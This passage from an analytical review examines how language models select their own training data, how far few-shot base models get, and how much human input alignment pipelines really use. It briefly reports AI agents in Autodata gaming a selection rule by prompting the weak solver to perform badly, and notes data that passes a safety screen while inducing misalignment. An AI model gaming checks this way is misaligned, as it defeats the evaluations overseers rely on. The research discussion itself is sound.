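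The sample also can't be representative of the pool, because the second model selected 17% of the sample but only 8% of the pool. If good pairs are rarer in the pool, precision is lower there. If 10% of pairs were good instead of 20%, the same selector's precision would be about a third. Even at the measured 52%, some 20,000 of the 41,821 pairs in the final training set would be bad by the researcher's standard.

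Humpback still improved, much as GPT-3 did when trained on its own flawed Self-Instruct data. "Bad" is also a strict label here, because a page that fails as an assistant's answer may still be fluent, informative and on topic.

Li and colleagues also trained LLaMA 7B on 100 examples from each selector. The win rates were 35.7% for the first model's choices, 37.7% for the second's and 41.0% for GPT-4's, each with a standard error of about 3 points. This is the expected order, and Li and colleagues use it to explain why a second round helps. But the largest difference is 1.2 times its standard error if the results are independent. The 5-point gain is also fairly modest, since at the measured precision GPT-4's 100 examples would have included twice as many good ones as the first model's.

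Selection also matters less when another step fixes the answers. Nguyen and colleagues had an assistant rewrite the web texts, and with Llama 2 7B, selecting texts before the rewriting raised the win rate only from 73.4% to 74.4%.

### Rules and outside scorers

Rules such as Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L limit are cheap and good at removing duplicates, but fluent wrong answers pass them.

A stronger model can catch some of those answers. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA on those, with the same settings as Alpaca. GPT-4 preferred this model to Alpaca on all four sets of test questions. Unlike many such studies, *AlpaGasus* also included human judges. Three participants compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and the filtered model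 won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

Two further comparisons show that the choice of examples caused the gain. A model trained on 9,000 random Alpaca examples did much worse than the filtered one. A model trained on the 39,000 examples that passed a looser cutoff of 4.0 was about as good as Alpaca. The same filter also worked on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees. A model trained on the best 2,996 beat one trained on all of them, so human-written data can need selection just as much.

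Discarding 82% of the data lowered the 7B model's MMLU score to 38.8%, compared with 40.9% for Alpaca and 36.9% for the random subset. Some of the discarded examples evidently taught the model something that MMLU measures, or helped it retain what it had already learned.

ChatGPT's ratings also carry the human preferences from its training into the data, as its answers would. Developers now select pretraining text in a similar way. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered by a classifier trained on Llama 3 70B Instruct's ratings of educational value. An assistant's ratings can therefore shape a base model before any fine-tuning starts.

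### The model as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 Open Assistant pairs chosen the same way as Humpback's. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The researchers averaged each answer's scores, used the best and worst answers as a preference pair, and dropped the prompt if the two tied.

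The researchers first tried Humpback's rating prompt and compared the model's scores with human rankings of Open Assistant answers. The model put two answers in the same order as people did only 26.6% of the time. They then wrote a prompt telling the model to award one point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and covering the whole question, and agreement rose to 65.1% without further training. They suggest the old prompt did worse because it posed a single multiple-choice question, which was hard for the model to break into parts.

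The 26.6% may understate how well Humpback's curator did its own task, which was mostly to recognize pages that were no answer at all. Open Assistant's answers were all written as replies to the prompt, and ranking them requires finer distinctions. Still, the result suggests that a better prompt could have improved Humpback's selection with almost no extra work.

Human rankings improved the judge further. Yuan and colleagues had the model write justifications and scores for ranked answers, kept 1,630 examples whose scores matched the human order, and trained the model on them. Its agreement with human rankings rose to 78.7%, then to 81.7% after two rounds of training on self-selected pairs. Without the 1,630 examples, the model scored nearly every answer a 4, which created so many ties that the first round produced only 541 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 when the examples were included.

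One experiment seems to contradict Humpback's results. Adding 11,254 answers that the model had rated 5 out of 5 to the ordinary fine-tuning data did not improve the model, which won 29% of comparisons with the seed-only model and lost 30%. Training on preference pairs did help. After the first round, the new model won 55.5% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 11.7%.

There are two likely reasons. First, a perfect score was weak evidence that an answer was good. People had ranked those answers first only about 42% of the time, and chance would give at least 35%, since prompts had fewer than three answers on average. Second, the model had written the answers itself, and training on text it would have written anyway teaches it little, as the zero gradient in plain self-training suggests. Humpback's selected texts, by contrast, came from people and contained things LLaMA would not have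 written. Preference pairs can add information even when the model wrote the answers, because they mark which of its tendencies to reduce.

### Agreement and difficulty as tests

For questions with a definite answer, a program can select examples without having a model rate them. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen3 4B two seed questions at a time and had it reason its way to both a new question and its answer. The model then solved the new question several times from scratch. If the most common answer differed from the original, the program discarded the question as wrongly answered or too hard.

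They compared this with two other filters, starting from 5,000 questions each time, and trained Qwen3 4B Base on the surviving questions with reinforcement learning. The score is an average over four math and science tests, on which the base model scored 36.1%.

| Filter | Questions kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| At least half of the new solutions agree with each other | 4,034 | 55.1% |
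| A reward model rates the solutions | 2,419 | 56.2% |
| The most common new answer matches the original | 2,926 | 57.2% |

The best filter improved the result while removing 41% of the data. It probably beats simple agreement because it uses the original answer, which the model produced while writing the problem. Several attempts at the finished question can all misread it in the same way, but the model is less likely to have made that mistake while writing it. If the same misconception affects both processes, the wrong answer still passes the filter.

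Open-ended requests have no single correct answer to compare against, so Yu and colleagues used a reward model to choose which requests to keep. This raised the average win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only from 53.9% to 54.7%. When the requests came from real users, the same filter added 3.9 points. Yu and colleagues attribute the larger gain to human requests being noisier, which gives the filter more to remove.

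A model learns little from questions it can already answer, even if the training examples are correct. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse et al., 2026) therefore selects questions that a strong model answers much better than a weak one. An AI agent reads a computer science paper and writes a question with a marking scheme. A weak solver with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion each try the question three times, and a judge model marks the answers. The agent keeps the question only if the strong solver averages at least 65%, the weak solver averages below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise, the agent tries again with feedback from the judge.

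An accepted question took 6.6 attempts on average. In 80% of the failed attempts, the question was too easy for the weak solver. The researchers then trained the weak solver on 1,300 accepted questions. On a test made of similar questions, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.63. Training on the same number of questions from CoT-Self-Instruct raised it to 0.50. The accepted questions also led to a higher score on a test built from CoT-Self-Instruct questions (0.77 compared with 0.73).

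Legal questions had the opposite problem. Ordinary prompting already gave a gap of 56 points, but the weak solver averaged only 16% and often scored zero on every attempt. The reinforcement learning algorithm compares a model's attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt scores zero. The fixed thresholds would have accepted most of these questions, so Kulikov and colleagues used a judge model to decide whether a question was suitable for training. This narrowed the gap to 42 points and raised the weak solver's average to 28%. After training, the small model scored 0.44 on a separate legal benchmark, compared with 0.40 for the strong solver that had helped select its data.

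All the models in Autodata are trained assistants, so the method provides little evidence of what a base model could do alone. It does show how agents can game a selection rule. Some tried to meet the criterion by instructing the weak solver, in its prompt, to be weak. The researchers tightened the constraints on the agents, which they describe as only a partial fix.

### Whether a model can see its own errors

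A model that selects its own training data will keep false answers that it incorrectly treats as true. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and the model can detect half of the errors. Removing those 20 answers and no correct ones cuts the error rate from 40% to 25%. But the model can't detect any of the remaining errors, so filtering again with the same model won't help. Training on the remaining answers may also entrench those errors.

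A related worry is self-preference, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines as a model favoring its own outputs over those of people and other models. Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference using questions with checkable answers. On a mathematics test, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Stronger models tended to be more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong, although they were wrong less often.

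Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that judges prefer their own answers out of favoritism. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right, whoever wrote it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier studies, and about half of the individual findings were no longer statistically significant.

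Some bias remained, and it was larger in some of the more capable judges. On open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5 3B was no more likely to choose its own inferior answer than an inferior answer from another source. The 14B and 32B versions were more likely to choose their own, by 9 and 12 percentage points, and Gemma 2 9B was more likely by 23.

The reason a judge accepts a wrong answer matters less for choosing training data than for ranking models, because the answer does the same damage in training whether the judge favored it or couldn't tell it was wrong. In their reply, Roytburg and colleagues thus mostly answer the charge of favoritism, but they don't solve the problem of errors the judge misses.

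How much either problem matters depends on what the model is selecting. Humpback's curator rated text that people had written, so it had no answers of its own to favor, though it may have overrated the machine-written instructions. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, every candidate came from the same model, so a general preference for its own work couldn't affect which one it chose, but a preference for a particular style could. Over three rounds, the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, which Yuan and colleagues note may explain part of the higher win rates. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference on open-ended tasks through response style and the choice of post-training data, which suggests style is part of the problem there too.

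A selector can also filter out errors in the data it was trained on. *Promptagator* (2022) trains a search system on machine-written queries, each generated from a known passage. The system then keeps a query only if it can find that passage again among its top results. This filtering removed many noisy queries and significantly improved the final search system. It probably works because correct matches follow a pattern that the system learns, while the errors vary. It would not work for errors that the generator makes consistently.

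Reasoning before the verdict may also help, but the evidence is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges that reasoned at length chose their own wrong answers less often. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit after controlling for question difficulty. Both findings could be right if reasoning mainly helps the judge solve the problem, which is what a model needs to do when selecting its training data.

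None of these selectors was built to detect examples that would make an assistant less safe, and filters built to do so can fail too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

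## How far a base model gets with a few examples or none

The pipelines described so far trained models on thousands of generated examples, often hundreds of thousands. It is hard to judge how much those examples helped without knowing what the same base model can do with almost no training data. If a short prompt already produces a decent assistant, pretraining explains most of the result and the generated data explains only the rest.

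### A thousand chosen examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 creative pieces from Reddit and 50 tasks from SuperNI, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were in the first person or referred to other answers, since an assistant wouldn't write that way.

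The project tested the "superficial alignment hypothesis," which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users."

Crowd workers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer it to a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, which had trained on 52 times as many examples. The test may have favored LIMA somewhat. One group of researchers wrote most of the handmade training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had been in close contact. The researchers also chose by hand when to stop training, because the usual loss didn't track the quality of the answers.

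In smaller experiments, adding more examples of the same kind helped little, while filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the rating ChatGPT gave the model's responses by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA was less impressive on safety. Its training data included 13 toxic or malicious requests with careful full or partial refusals. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 among them that had malicious intent.

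### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the effect of alignment token by token:

1. An assistant answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the assistant's answer so far.
3. The researchers record how highly the base model ranks the token that the assistant chose next.

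Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the assistant's token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The other tokens mostly reflected style, such as "However" and "Here", or caution, such as "cannot". The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

This is good evidence that the facts in an answer come from pretraining, but the percentages make the difference look smaller than it is. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have ranked a different token first about 45 times, even when given the assistant's own text up to that point. When the base model writes on its own, one different word near the start can lead to a different answer, and "cannot" may decide whether the model helps at all. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* compares this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could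 still be very hard to work out which of the others to change.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behavior from a prompt. Their method, URIAL, adds 1,011 tokens before the user's question. These contain a system prompt (general instructions about the assistant's role) and three worked examples. One example is about renewable energy, another asks how a detective can lawfully get a confession, and the third asks how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers in the examples typically restate the question, give a numbered list and end with a summary.

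GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Developer's own assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A single example was enough to bring Llama 2 70B to a score of 4.62. The style of the examples mattered a lot. Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written ones. Even its rating for factual accuracy was lower with plain examples (3.56) than with URIAL (4.16), although the model's knowledge was the same. URIAL's examples may have led to more careful answers, or the judge may have rated polished answers as more accurate than they were.

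URIAL's prompt is also partly based on trained assistants. Lin and colleagues structured the example answers like ChatGPT's and adapted the system prompt from Llama 2 Chat. They don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, which they think may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, used a search program to pick the most relevant examples for each question, about nine on average, from a pool of 9,716. This raised Llama 2 13B's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 11.4% to 78.4%, compared with 84.1% for Meta's assistant of the same size. Random examples from the same pool gave 62.9%. GPT-3.5-turbo had written all the answers in the pool, so the base model was imitating an assistant's text even though its weights never changed. The method also relies on more data than nine examples, because different questions may need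 different ones.

### Where prompting falls behind

URIAL did less well on MT-Bench, an established benchmark. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare URIAL with finished assistants. These are four of the paper's nine comparisons.

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Assistant, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Assistant, second turn |
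|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the assistant on the first turn only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the assistant's first-turn score rose by 1.6 points and URIAL's by 0.1. Three examples evidently don't elicit most of what Meta's newer training added.

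Second-turn scores were low partly because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. Adding them raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the 7.73 of Meta's assistant, and barely helped Mistral 7B v0.2. Scores stopped improving after about 10 to 30 examples.

Some of URIAL's success comes from how the program picks tokens. When the program always took the most probable token and penalized repetition, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples, compared with 7.00 using URIAL. This may not hold for every base model, since Lin and colleagues also took the most probable token and their Llama 2 models did badly without examples.

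Removing URIAL's written rules while keeping its examples barely changed its MT-Bench score, which is a reason to doubt that Dromedary's sixteen principles contributed much to its helpfulness. However, URIAL's rules are more general than Dromedary's principles, and MT-Bench does not test safety.

Dromedary-2 shows why such controls are needed. Before reinforcement learning, it scored about the same as Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, URIAL with the same base model averaged 7.11, and Llama 2 Chat averaged 7.20. Relative to Llama 2 Chat, training on Llama 2's answers to some 150,000 prompts therefore achieved about as much as putting three examples in the prompt. The training usefully removed the need for that prompt, but it's hard to argue from these scores that it made a much better assistant.

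### Training on answers alone, or on poems

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* replaces every instruction $x$ in LIMA's data with an empty string. This changes the loss on the response $y$ from $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to $-\log p_\theta(y)$, so the model trains on answers without the requests they belong to. The researchers also trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title.

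The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against the same base model trained on LIMA's full pairs, so 50% would mean the instructions made no difference.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
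| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone works because the base model can already match answers to requests. Given an instruction, Llama 2 7B assigned the right answer a higher probability than an answer to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. The base model fails to answer because it assigns other continuations, such as another question, a higher probability than any answer. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they put examples in the prompt. For Mistral 7B v0.2, examples with the questions removed worked nearly as well as complete ones (scores of 6.94 and 6.99), while pairing each question with the wrong answer lowered the score to 5.04.

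The results from narrow tasks are more surprising. A model trained only on mathematics problems explained in ordinary prose how US states got their names. It still ended many answers to unrelated questions with four hash marks and a number, as in its training data. Of the narrow tasks, only chess failed, and the model trained on it answered nearly everything with a chess game.

The researchers then tried to get the same effect with no training. They multiplied the base model's probabilities by those of a tiny hand-written model:

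$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $w$ is the next token, $x$ is the text so far and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The hand-written part has three rules. It makes ending the answer steadily more likely as the answer grows, changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts (words such as "I" and "should" become less likely), and penalizes tokens that the answer already contains. With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing the rule about ending cut this to 10.4%, more than removing either of the others, which fits GPT-3's trouble with stopping.

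A win rate of 24% is poor, since the opponent is a small model trained on about a thousand examples. The researchers also tuned the rules by hand on a separate set of prompts, so the rules contain some human knowledge of how base models fail. But the experiment shows that a base model needs very little help to start producing some usable answers, so a large improvement over an unprompted base model is weak evidence that a pipeline works well.

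### Whether alignment teaches only style

Humpback is evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, because it kept improving with more good data well beyond LIMA's thousand examples. The two findings are compatible if the improvement comes from variety, since Zhou and colleagues added more examples from one source, while Humpback's web text added new topics and tasks.

Tests of particular skills also count against the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's examples or 1,000 examples of one task. The task-specific examples worked far better on school mathematics and on questions that take several steps of reasoning. If training only had to teach an assistant's style, LIMA's examples should have done about as well.

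Much of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "superficial." Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

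where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program that can use them. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so all three can be compared in bits.

A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics. None of the base models tested scored above 29.6% unaided. The best scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, required about 1.25 megabytes, and the smaller SmolLM3 kept improving at mathematics until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. Shorter programs may exist. These results suggest that a little information can greatly improve a base model's performance, which supports Zhou and colleagues, but the best performance can require far more information than a prompt contains.

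Safety training may also change more than the style of the assistant's replies. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 study, found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. But *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found that a preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones is small or absent in base models and emerges in post-training. After that training, the preference also affects what the model predicts a user will write, which would not be expected if the model had learned only a style for its own replies.

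### Base models that have already seen instructions

All these controls assume that the base model has not already had instruction tuning. The February 2024 OLMo model in the experiments above fits that assumption fairly well, because its developers did not deliberately include instruction data in pretraining. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, and may still call the result a base model. The mid-training pool for OLMo's successor, OLMo 2, contained 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

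*Olmo 3* (2025) lists the full contents of the next generation's mid-training data. The 100 billion tokens include 5 billion from FLAN, more than 8 billion of reasoning written by other models, and 1.1 billion from Tülu 3, a dataset made for instruction tuning. The Tülu 3 portion alone is nearly 1,500 times the size of LIMA's training set. The developers replaced the special chat markers with blank lines between messages, but the content is still requests and answers. They included it to prepare the model for post-training.

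*OctoThinker* (2025) calls the early use of instruction data "an increasingly common practice." *EngGPT2* (2026) describes mid-training on public post-training datasets in the project's own chat format, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 60-billion-token stage that is about 30% general chat. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that making even about 1% of the samples instruction data significantly reduces the instruction tuning needed later.

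Assistant transcripts that end up in web text by accident seem to matter less. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several datasets. It never appeared in the Pile, an older pretraining dataset, and appeared about 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one. In OLMo 2's instruction-tuning data, it appeared 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens. When asked directly about its inner life, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model spoke as an AI in only 0.8% of its continuations. These results don't rule out a larger effect, because larger models might pick up more from the same text, Dolma only approximates OLMo 2's pretraining data, and a transcript can teach assistant behavior without containing that phrase.

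Base models can also learn to be helpful from the people in their training text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a finished assistant's internal activity that corresponds to its assistant character, then pushes the matching base models along it. These base models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of human, and an assistant's idea that it is an AI seems to come mostly from later training. Ordinary text is full of people answering questions, which would explain why early base models needed so little to start doing the same.

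A claim of alignment "from scratch" therefore needs more support for a typical base model of 2026 than for GPT-3. Researchers would have to publish the mid-training data or start from a checkpoint saved before mid-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did with Olmo 3. Otherwise, some of the behavior they credit to their pipeline may come from instruction data that someone else supplied, and any human work in that data should count as human input. Even an early checkpoint is not entirely clean. Olmo 3's initial pretraining data includes documents collected as late as December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

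## Counting the human input that remains

The papers on the four main pipelines all report low figures for human input. Wang and colleagues call Self-Instruct, which uses 175 seed tasks, "almost annotation-free". Sun and colleagues report fewer than 300 lines of human annotation for Dromedary, and six examples, 31 principles and no preference labels for Dromedary-2. Li and colleagues count about 3,000 annotated examples for Humpback. These figures measure different things, and some omit material described elsewhere in the same papers.

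The table lists what people supplied for training, apart from the pretraining text.

| | Self-Instruct | Dromedary | Dromedary-2 | Humpback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 175 seed tasks | Fewer than 300 lines | 6 examples, 31 principles, no preference labels | 3,200 examples |
| Example answers | 175, plus a few extra | 6, plus those in the 175 seed tasks | 7 | 3,200 |
| Prompts | 175 | 195 | About 157,500 | 3,200 |
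| Principles | None | 16 | 49 | None |
| Preference labels | None | None | 320,000 | Volunteers' rankings, used to pick the seeds |
| Human-written source text | None | None | None | 41,821 web passages |
| Borrowed data | None | 175 seed tasks, 910 identity examples | Nearly all prompts, all 320,000 preferences, one example answer | All seeds and web text |

### Where the claims and the methods differ

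Self-Instruct's figure for human input is nearly complete, because the training used no human preferences. The only extra examples are in the prompts for filling in new tasks with GPT-3, where some seed tasks have two or three worked examples instead of one.

Dromedary's total of 216 consists of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five examples. The seed prompts include the 175 Self-Instruct tasks, which other people had written. The total omits 910 question-and-answer pairs about the model's name and origin, which Sun and colleagues adapted from the Vicuna project. Including them would raise it to 1,126. But these pairs made up only 0.4% of the examples in that round of training and taught the model little besides its identity, so omitting them hardly affects the main result.

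The figure also omits several longer pieces of writing. Sun and colleagues wrote the prompt for verbose cloning and a self-introduction for the model, and they borrowed some of Alpaca's wording for generating new questions.

Dromedary-2 has the largest gap. Sun and colleagues first say that all their data consists of prompts without example responses. Two paragraphs later, they list 320,000 preferences between responses, which they used to pretrain the reward model. Half are human choices from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between assistant answers. The other half come from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which they call "synthetic", although its labels are based on Reddit users' votes. They may use that word because nobody asked those users to compare two answers directly, but people still supplied the judgments.

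The borrowed preferences did much of the work. The table shows how often three judges agreed with people on Anthropic's test pairs.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning, asked directly | 68.4% | 54.3% |
| Reward model trained only on the borrowed preferences | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| Finished reward model, given suitable principles | 72.1% | 71.2% |

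The self-generated labels added less than one percentage point to either score. This test somewhat favors the borrowed data, because half of that data comes from the same Anthropic collection as the test pairs. The self-generated labels also taught the reward model to follow written guidelines, which these two scores barely measure. Still, the model that wrote the labels did only slightly better than chance on harmlessness, so its labels alone seem unlikely to have produced a reward model that was right 71% of the time.

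Most of Dromedary-2's prompts also came from existing sources. About 90,000 came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, and 40,000 came from OpenOrca, which draws on older instruction datasets. Open Assistant and Dolly supplied 10,000 each, and Sun and colleagues added 7,500 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. They kept only the user's first message and discarded the answers, so they weren't distilling ChatGPT's responses. But a large supply of real requests is still valuable human input. In their comparison of human input, they list 15,000 human demonstrations for the assistant trained on Dolly's data, but nothing for their own use of 10,000 prompts from the same dataset.

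There are smaller differences too. Sun and colleagues describe the six examples as manually crafted, but they copied the sixth from FastChat, Vicuna's code project. Their count of 31 principles includes the 17 for writing answers and the 14 for reinforcement learning. It omits the ten used to label pairs (five of which reappear word for word among the 14), the reversed version of each of those ten, and the three rules against habits the model had learned to exploit. With these included and each different wording counted once, the total is 49.

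Li and colleagues are more open about what Humpback used. Their results table gives both the 3,000 annotated examples and a total of 45,000, which includes the web passages. People wrote those passages for other purposes, so Li and colleagues don't count them as annotation. The passages contain about 70 million characters, compared with 3.4 million in the seed answers, so most of the human writing Humpback used came from the web.

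Producing the 3,200 seeds also took more work than writing 3,200 replies. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), more than 13,000 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks for the project. They wrote prompts and replies, labeled both for quality, and ranked the assistant replies. Humpback's seeds are top-ranked replies, so people had to write and rank other replies to identify them. Buying 3,200 replies of the same quality would mean paying for the rejected ones as well, or for writers good enough to make ranking unnecessary.

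### Lines, examples and comparisons

Adding up the numbers in the first table would be misleading because the items differ so much in size and effort. A "line" can be a short rule or a complete task. The Self-Instruct seed file puts each task on one line, including its input and answer, however long they are. One of Dromedary's five "examples" is a conversation about sorting a list, with a follow-up question and a second answer. That is why the table lists six answers for Dromedary and seven for Dromedary-2.

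The size of a dataset can depend on what is counted. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) gives Open Assistant's total as 161,443 messages. The training and validation files have 88,838 rows, but these include assistant messages as well as user messages, so not every row is a prompt. There are 55,507 user messages, and 22,079 English prompts remain after removing duplicates and checking length.

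These differences affect the comparisons between assistants. In the Dromedary paper, Sun and colleagues list 161,000 annotations for Open Assistant's own model, and Li and colleagues use the same figure. In the Dromedary-2 paper, Sun and colleagues instead list 69,614 demonstrations and 39,670 preferences. Each of Humpback's 3,200 examples contains a prompt and an answer, for a total of 6,400 messages, so comparing 3,200 with 161,000 messages makes the reduction look twice as large as it is.

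InstructGPT's totals have similar problems. The Dromedary paper lists 77,000 annotations for it, which matches the number of prompts in its three training steps combined, but nobody labeled the roughly 31,000 prompts in the last step. The Dromedary-2 paper lists 33,207 preferences, but that is the number of prompts for which labelers ranked answers. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The 1.4 million preferences listed in the same column for Meta's Llama 2 Chat are individual comparisons, so the two figures measure different things.

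Measuring human input in bits instead of items still doesn't show how much work it took. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic carry at most 160,000 bits. Dromedary's prompt of principles and examples is about 1,800 tokens, or very roughly 7,000 characters, which is 56,000 bits as plain text. By this measure, the comparisons are less than three times as large as the prompt. But at one minute each, the comparisons would take about 2,700 hours, while a few people could write the prompt in days.

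A better measure of labor is

$$H = \sum_i n_i\, t_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of items of type $i$ and $t_i$ is the average time that people spent on each. The claimed totals give $n_i$ for some types and leave out others, and none of the four papers reports $t_i$. Even total hours would not capture everything, because an hour spent choosing rules for every future answer has more influence than an hour spent ranking answers to a few prompts.

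### Labor removed and labor moved

All four pipelines greatly reduce how much people write for each new assistant, although the machine-written answers are often worse. LLaMA wrote the 258,878 filtered answers used for Dromedary's first round of training, and GPT-3 wrote the Self-Instruct examples for less than one cent each, a small fraction of what human annotation costs. Dromedary-2 also removed the need to rank its own outputs during reinforcement learning.

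The other remaining work shifts from many labelers to a few researchers and includes deciding what the model should learn. Wang and colleagues point out that including coding tasks among the seeds makes GPT-3 more likely to generate coding tasks, so whoever writes the seeds partly decides what the assistant will be good at. Principles have an even broader effect, because each applies to thousands of answers.

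InstructGPT's labelers also worked from written guidelines, but they made many individual judgments that the guidelines didn't fully settle. In Dromedary, the researchers' principles and examples replace those judgments, and the model determines how to apply them. Sun and colleagues recognize this as a problem and suggest that a wider group of people, including ethicists, should help write the principles.

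Someone also has to notice when the model goes wrong. The researchers devised verbose cloning and Dromedary-2's three rules against bad habits only after reading flawed outputs. They also found that 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning usually worked best for Dromedary-2, which they could learn only by comparing versions of the model. People identified the bad habits in this project, though the researchers suggest that a language model could eventually describe them.

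Filters take similar work. Li and colleagues removed web passages whose headings were empty, were all in capitals or contained phrases such as "free newsletter". Someone had to look at bad passages to write these rules. One of the researchers also labeled 250 examples to check how well the model selected its own data.

Evaluation can take more work than writing the seeds. For Self-Instruct, two researchers each rated the answers of eight models to 252 instructions, for a total of 4,032 ratings. For Humpback, four researchers compared pairs of answers to 200 prompts to find ten suitable questions for screening evaluators. If each researcher judged every pair, that took 800 judgments before the real evaluation began. These judgments did not directly train either model, and developers using RLHF must also evaluate their models. But with less labeling during training, evaluation becomes one of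 the main times people see what the model does.

### A lower cost or inherited supervision

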